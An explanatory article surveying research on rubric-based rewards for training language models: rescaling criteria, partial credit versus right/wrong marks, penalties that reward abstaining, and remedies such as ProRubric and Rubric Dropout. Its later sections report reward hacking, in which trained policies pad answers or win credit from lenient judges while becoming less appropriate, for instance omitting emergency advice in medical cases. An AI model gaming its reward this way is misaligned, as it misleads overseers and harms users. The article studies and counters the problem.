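When the judge is uncertain or its output is unusable, the benchmark records no score and leaves the answer out of averages and training rewards. This is better than failing an answer because the judge is uncertain. Leaving out these answers could still bias training if the judge is most often uncertain about unusual methods, because the policy would then learn mainly from conventional ones. Pricope did not train a model on these rewards, so the effects of the cap and the missing scores are untested.

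### Rescaling each criterion

A weighted sum can hide differences on a criterion where all the scores are close together, because the other criteria then account for nearly all of the difference in reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of copying text from an image, where an answer with one mistake and an answer with ten can both score above 0.9.

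The method rescales each criterion's scores within the group of answers, then adds up each answer's scores across the criteria. If every answer passes a set threshold, the rescaled scores range from 0.5 to 1. If every answer fails it, they range from 0 to 0.5, and if some pass and some fail, they range from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, raw scores of 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99 become 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The threshold stops a group of uniformly bad answers from getting high scores.

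Rescaling also magnifies grading noise. If two answers deserve the same score but a grading error changes one from 0.98 to 0.97, their rescaled scores are still 1 and 0.5.

The method also sets the total reward to zero if an answer fails an essential criterion or gets less than full credit on two of them. Because this rule uses the rescaled scores, an answer that scored 0.98 on two essential criteria would get no reward if another answer scored 0.99 on both. This rule may be too harsh when the criteria measure small differences in accuracy.

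Yu and colleagues trained a vision-language model on three data sets and compared their reward with a right/wrong one. Average scores on 15 benchmarks rose from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. The main comparison changes the rubric, grading and aggregation together, so it doesn't show whether rescaling helped.

### Graded and right/wrong rewards compared

Computer programs allow a cleaner comparison, because the same tests can give either kind of reward. A right/wrong reward requires a program to pass every test, while a graded reward is the fraction it passes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained three models with each reward and kept everything else the same. The table gives the share of new problems that the models solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16:

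| Model and method | One attempt, right/wrong | One attempt, graded | 16 attempts, right/wrong | 16 attempts, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| Same model, leave-one-out | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

In the first row's experiment, the graded reward sped up early learning, but the advantage disappeared. With 16 attempts, the graded reward did worse in all four comparisons.

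The graded reward did provide more varied scores. Among the groups with any variation, 77.5 per cent had at least three different scores. But the fraction of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. A crude program can pass most tests, while one with the right method and a small bug can fail many. When no program in a group passed everything, the updates from partly successful programs pointed in different directions and tended to cancel out.

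Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, also found that rewarding the plain fraction of tests passed could do worse than a right/wrong reward, but they got better results by changing the tests' weights. They attribute the plain fraction's weakness to easy tests outnumbering hard ones. On 53 per cent of the problems in one training set, more than 90 per cent of the tests already had pass rates above 80 per cent for Qwen3-8B.

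Suppose a problem has nine easy tests and one hard one. If all tests count equally, a program that passes only the easy tests scores 0.9, and one that passes the hard test and six easy ones scores 0.7. If the nine easy tests together had the same weight as the hard one, the scores would be 0.5 and 0.83. Wang and colleagues' method similarly lowers the weight of a test when many others are about as difficult. It also raises the weight of tests that the current policy rarely passes and adds a separate reward for passing every test. The method improved the share of problems solved in one attempt by up to 8.83 percentage points over other methods.

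Li and colleagues had also tried giving harder tests more weight, and switching from graded to right/wrong rewards a third of the way through training. Neither method consistently beat right/wrong rewards alone. Wang and colleagues update the difficulty of each test as the policy improves and reward complete success throughout. This may explain their better results, though their different models and data could also be the cause.

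Graded rewards have looked better on tasks where the rubric checks what the right/wrong mark ignores. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) compared three rewards on Qwen2.5-7B, and separate rubric criteria led to the best results on MMLU-Pro. A judge's overall rating also gave varied scores, but they were noisy. Gunjal and colleagues, by contrast, preferred an overall score, although their judge saw a detailed rubric before giving it.

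In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained tool-using models to act safely. Their rubric covers the choice of tools, the inputs to them, the final response and helpfulness. On Qwen3-8B, training with it reduced the average risk score to 15.9 per cent, against 24.2 and 26.0 per cent for two simpler rewards based on yes/no checks. On Qwen3-14B the scores were much closer, at 24.8 per cent against 26.4 and 27.7. The rubric also contained more information about what the model should do, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grading on a finer scale.

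These results suggest that partial credit is worth using when it measures progress that a right/wrong mark misses. Adding more score levels doesn't guarantee better training by itself. On tasks with a reliable final check, a developer should keep that check in the reward and compare the results with those from a training run that uses only right/wrong rewards.

### Credit for not answering

Right/wrong marks also encourage guessing. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both get zero, so any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) found that nine of the ten popular evaluations they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

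They propose giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. If the respondent's chance of being right is *p*, answering is worthwhile when

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0$$

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. A threshold of 50 per cent requires a penalty of 1 point, and 90 per cent requires 9. For 75 per cent the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.

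Exams with negative marking use the same principle. Kalai and colleagues mention India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. On a four-option item with a penalty of a third of a point, a blind guess scores zero on average, which corresponds to a threshold of 25 per cent. An exam that gives 4 marks for a right answer and deducts 1 for a wrong one has a threshold of 20 per cent, so a blind guess among four options gains marks on average. A language model that gives medical advice may need a much higher threshold than either.

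Exam candidates usually know the penalty for wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to state the confidence threshold in the prompt too. The same model can then answer more or less cautiously depending on the threshold. If the threshold is hidden, a model that answers at the right rate under a mild penalty will answer too often under a severe one.

The penalty also changes what GRPO teaches. Suppose two of four responses are correct, one is wrong and one is "I don't know":

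| Response | Right/wrong mark | Advantage | Reward with *t* = 0.75 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (each) | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.76 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1.00 | −3 | −1.68 |

Training with right/wrong marks discourages "I don't know" as strongly as the wrong answer. Adding the penalty makes training slightly encourage "I don't know", because only two of the three attempted answers were right, which is below the 75 per cent threshold.

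This only works if the policy sometimes declines to answer. If all four responses are wrong, they all get −3 and the policy learns nothing. Some models rarely decline unless the prompt is worded the right way. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B was told to decline when its confidence fell below a stated threshold, but did so less than 5 per cent of the time until the threshold reached 80 per cent. Rewording the prompt fixed this, so before training starts, a developer should check how often the policy declines.

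Large penalties also require an accurate grader. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an answer marked wrong may be a valid one that the key doesn't list. With a threshold of 90 per cent, such a mistake lowers the policy's reward by 10 points, from 1 to −9. If the grader rejects 10 per cent of correct answers, even a policy that is always right gains nothing on average by answering. Unless the developer improves the key or lowers the penalty, training could teach the policy to decline questions it can answer.

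A developer can also accidentally design a reward that favours unfinished work. Loye and colleagues give a fixed reward of −0.5 to any run that stops before the end, while a finished run can get −1 or less. A model that is likely to do very badly is therefore better off not finishing.

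## Testing whether a trained model earns credit without answering better

A policy's reward usually rises during training, but its answers may not improve. With a rubric reward, this can happen in three ways:

- The judge gives credit for something that isn't in the answer.
- The rubric leaves out something important, such as whether the answer's claims are true.
- The rubric includes the most important thing, but an answer can make up for missing it by meeting easier criteria.

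A more accurate judge would stop false credit, but it wouldn't fill a gap in the rubric or stop easy criteria from outweighing a critical one.

### How easy criteria outweigh a critical one

Suppose a user asks about sudden chest pain. The rubric gives 5 points for telling them to call an ambulance and 1 point for each of ten lesser things, such as listing possible causes. A padded answer does all ten lesser things but never mentions an ambulance. An urgent answer tells the user to call an ambulance and does four of the lesser things. With a weighted sum, the padded answer earns 10/15, or 0.67, and the urgent answer earns 9/15, or 0.60. If they were the only two answers in a group, GRPO would give the padded answer an advantage of +1 and the urgent answer −1.

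The ambulance criterion already has five times the weight of any other, but it would have to be worth more than 10 points to guarantee that an answer that meets it outscores one that doesn't. The easy criteria are also simpler to learn, because a policy can add a line about drinking water to any answer, while making the right decision may take medical reasoning that the policy can't do reliably.

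### Higher scores and worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) studies this effect in models trained on medical questions. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using a weighted sum of criteria as the reward, with 20 to 30 criteria for a typical question. They then measured rubric coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Rubric coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each conversation, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria, held out from training, for whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

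Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters that met neither of the physicians' two criteria. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied the physicians' criteria, so no clinician judged these answers. On a separate set of answers that physicians had labelled, its agreement with the physicians was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. GPT-5.6-luna gave lower scores overall, but its appropriateness scores also fell sharply, from 33.7 to 14.4. When the two judges compared answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 66 per cent of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94 per cent.

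The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time:

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled in weight | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty for moving away from the untrained model | 28.4 | 49.3 |
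| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Halving the limit made answers 42 per cent shorter but hardly changed their appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help either. Only 13.5 per cent of the criteria were critical, so even with triple weight they may have made up less than half of the total weight. The penalty preserved most of the appropriateness, but mainly by preventing the policy from learning.

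Combining the same criteria differently recovered about a third of the loss, which is good evidence that the weighted sum caused part of it. Still, none of the rewards did as well as fine-tuning the model on ready-made answers, which raised appropriateness to 66.3 with about the same coverage as the best rubric reward. But fine-tuning reduced the model's skill elsewhere, with the 8B model scoring 12 points lower on GPQA Diamond.

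### All-or-nothing groups and failure clauses

The rewritten groups in the last row of the table come from the paper's own method, ProRubric. Before training, a language model sorts each checklist's criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short description. A group's weight is the total weight of its criteria, and an answer earns that weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each description ends with a failure clause, which lists faults that lose the answer all credit for the group, such as delaying urgent care.

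Suppose the ambulance criterion shares a group with three of the lesser criteria, and the other seven form a second group. The padded answer's reward falls from 0.67 to 0.47, because it completes only the group of seven. The urgent answer earns 0.53 if it meets all three lesser criteria in the ambulance group, but nothing if it misses any of them.

If the policy meets each criterion independently, the benefit of making criterion *i* more likely is

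$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{j\neq i}p_j$$

Here *W*ₖ is the weight of the criterion's group, and the *p*ⱼ are the probabilities of meeting the other criteria in that group. Meeting an easy criterion adds little to the expected score while the policy usually misses a hard one in the same group. In a weighted sum, it would add the same amount whatever else the answer contains.

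The sorting needs care because a minor omission can make an answer fail a whole group. In one of the paper's examples, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. An answer that advises going to hospital still fails the emergency group if it omits the advice not to eat or drink.

The all-or-nothing rule may not be essential. Appropriateness was 36.3 when each group could earn partial credit, and 36.7 when the judge gave one overall score for the original checklist. Gunjal and colleagues also got better results from an overall score than from a weighted sum. Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs. GPT-5.6-luna scored the plain groups slightly above the rewritten ones.

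ProRubric also remains far below the untrained model's 54.1. It still adds the groups' weights, so an answer can make up for failing one group by completing others. Answers still averaged 9,800 characters.

The effect also depends on the subject. On a general measure of appropriateness, training with a weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in creative and practical writing. In science, combining the original criteria differently recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5.

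### Finding the problem before training

A developer can look for these incentives without training a model. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how much each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | Groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
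| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the main advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Paraphrasing shouldn't affect the reward, so changes of about a point are probably noise. Under the weighted sum, naming an item raises the reward far more than deleting the main advice lowers it. Grouping removes the reward for naming, and the failure clauses heavily penalize the needless test. But all three rewards fall only slightly when the main advice is deleted, which may help explain why appropriateness stayed low.

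### Separating judge errors from gaps in the rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues had reported a similar reversal in May 2026 in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used a panel of three stronger judges to separate two causes, errors by the training judge and gaps in the rubric. They looked for errors by comparing the training judge's verdicts with the panel's on the same rubric, and for gaps by comparing the panel's preferences with and without the rubric.

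They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
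| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, most of the apparent progress was false. The judges' errors fell into three types that were about equally common. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when meeting the criterion required assuming something the answer didn't state, or when the content was related to the criterion but didn't match it. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same.

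Using a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, for medical training didn't solve the whole problem. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics included too little about what to avoid. About 90 per cent of the weight went to including something, and only 9 per cent to being correct or avoiding a fault. This evidence is correlational and comes from one training run per setting. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has stronger evidence for its own explanation, because it changed how the criteria were combined while keeping their wording fixed.

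But one of that paper's experiments also supports the explanation that the rubrics have gaps. The researchers added a criterion to every rubric requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. With a weighted sum, this raised the appropriateness score from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping the original criteria did. With ProRubric, it raised the score from 36.8 to 43.1. Both causes therefore seem to matter, but the size of the improvement is less certain because the new criterion nearly duplicates the physicians' criteria used to measure it.

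### Other remedies

ProRubric changes how a reward combines the judge's verdicts. Three other methods change the verdicts, the criteria that count at each step, or the text of the rubric.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) addresses credit given for empty assurances. In its example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have check-ups and whether that depends on where they live. One criterion is met only if the answer asks for the patient's location. The model only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

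To measure the problem, researchers took 1,000 answers that the judge had credited and deleted from each one everything that met a particular criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 per cent of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 per cent. When the researchers deleted only generic statements, the figures were 93.1 and 95.0 per cent.

In MetaRubric, the judge scores an answer three times on each criterion, for whether it satisfies the criterion, contains the required content and supports its claims. Only the lowest score counts, so scores of 0.9, 0 and 0.8 give 0. A small second model also tries to answer factual questions using only the policy's response, to check that the response contains the facts. Between stages of training, the method rewords unclear criteria and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy often fails.

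On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with fixed answers, MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0 to 20.4 points. But it beat the best of three other training algorithms by only 0.2 to 1.8 points, with one run of each. Removing the evidence checks lowered scores on two other medical benchmarks by 1.2 and 2.6 points. MetaRubric also takes the most computation to run of the four, because it needs extra scores for every criterion, a second version of each prompt, a bank of questions and further grading between stages.

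In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly leave out some of the criteria at each training step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so comparisons between them stay fair. The judge still grades every criterion in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

In the chest-pain example, if half of the criteria were left out, the urgent answer would win nearly every time the ambulance criterion was kept and lose every time it was dropped. Training would no longer consistently favour the padded answer, but it wouldn't consistently favour the urgent one either.

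The researchers trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the policy on other benchmarks every 20 steps. These are Claude's scores for Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About half left out | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Leaving out criteria mainly slowed the decline after the peak. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a better model than training longer with criteria left out. Leaving out 60 per cent of the criteria did slightly worse than using them all, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything important. Nearly all of these results come from single training runs.

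Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria test the same thing, dropping each with a probability of one half removes all three only an eighth of the time. A variant that drops similar criteria together raised Claude's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

The RubricArmor method (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Rubric Armor*) repairs the rubric before training. One model writes an answer that passes every criterion but fails the task. If a judge that can't see the rubric confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric to catch it. For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France would give full marks to an answer that also says Paris is in Asia.

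The repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 74.0 per cent for the best competing method and 70.1 per cent for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Policies trained on these rubrics had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons, often by small margins. Each rubric needs to be repaired only once, which takes up to seven rounds of model calls.

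RubricArmor can't detect compensation between criteria. An attack counts only if the answer gets full marks, and the padded answer about chest pain doesn't. The final reward is also an equally weighted sum, so easy criteria can still outweigh a critical one.

| Method | What it changes | Extra cost | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRubric | How verdicts combine | One rewrite of each rubric | Compensation between groups |
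| MetaRubric | How the judge gives credit, plus wording and weights | More judging throughout training | A weighted sum |
| Rubric Dropout | Which criteria count at each step | No extra judging | Judge errors and missing criteria |
| RubricArmor | The rubric's text | Up to seven rounds per rubric | An equally weighted sum |

None of the four papers compares its method with the other three, so there is little basis for ranking them. The choice should depend on which fault a developer finds.

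### A test plan

1. Edit some answers before training. Delete the content that a criterion requires, delete the main advice, and add a relevant term without explaining it. Include paraphrases to measure noise. In the coat problem, deleting the calculation of £192 should remove the first point. If it doesn't, fix the judge or the rubric before training.

2. Hold out some criteria. Someone who didn't write the training rubric should write them, and they should cover the main decision, false claims and unnecessary material. Use separate questions for choosing when to stop training and for reporting the final result.

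3. Apply the training rubric with a different judge every 20 to 25 steps, and save the policy each time. The judge should come from another model family. In the medical experiment, a judge related to the training judge put the fall in appropriateness at only 8.2 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro put it at 28.1. If frequent grading costs too much, Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less likely the policy would be to write them without it. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

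4. Compare the trained and untrained models without a rubric. Hide which model wrote each answer, show every pair in both orders, and use at least two judges. On science questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in only 15. DeepSeek-V4-Pro valued the longer answers' completeness more.

5. Have experts review a random sample of pairs without knowing which model wrote each answer. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on the share they prefer is about 10 percentage points. They should also review pairs on which the judges disagree, but report those separately because they aren't typical.

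The pattern of results suggests which part of the reward to change:

| Result after training | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The training judge's score rises, but a different judge's score on the same rubric doesn't | Credit for absent content | The judge or unclear criteria |
| Both judges' scores rise, but the policy meets critical criteria less often | Compensation | How the criteria combine |
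| Both scores rise and the policy still meets critical criteria, but experts prefer the untrained model | A gap in the rubric | The list of criteria |
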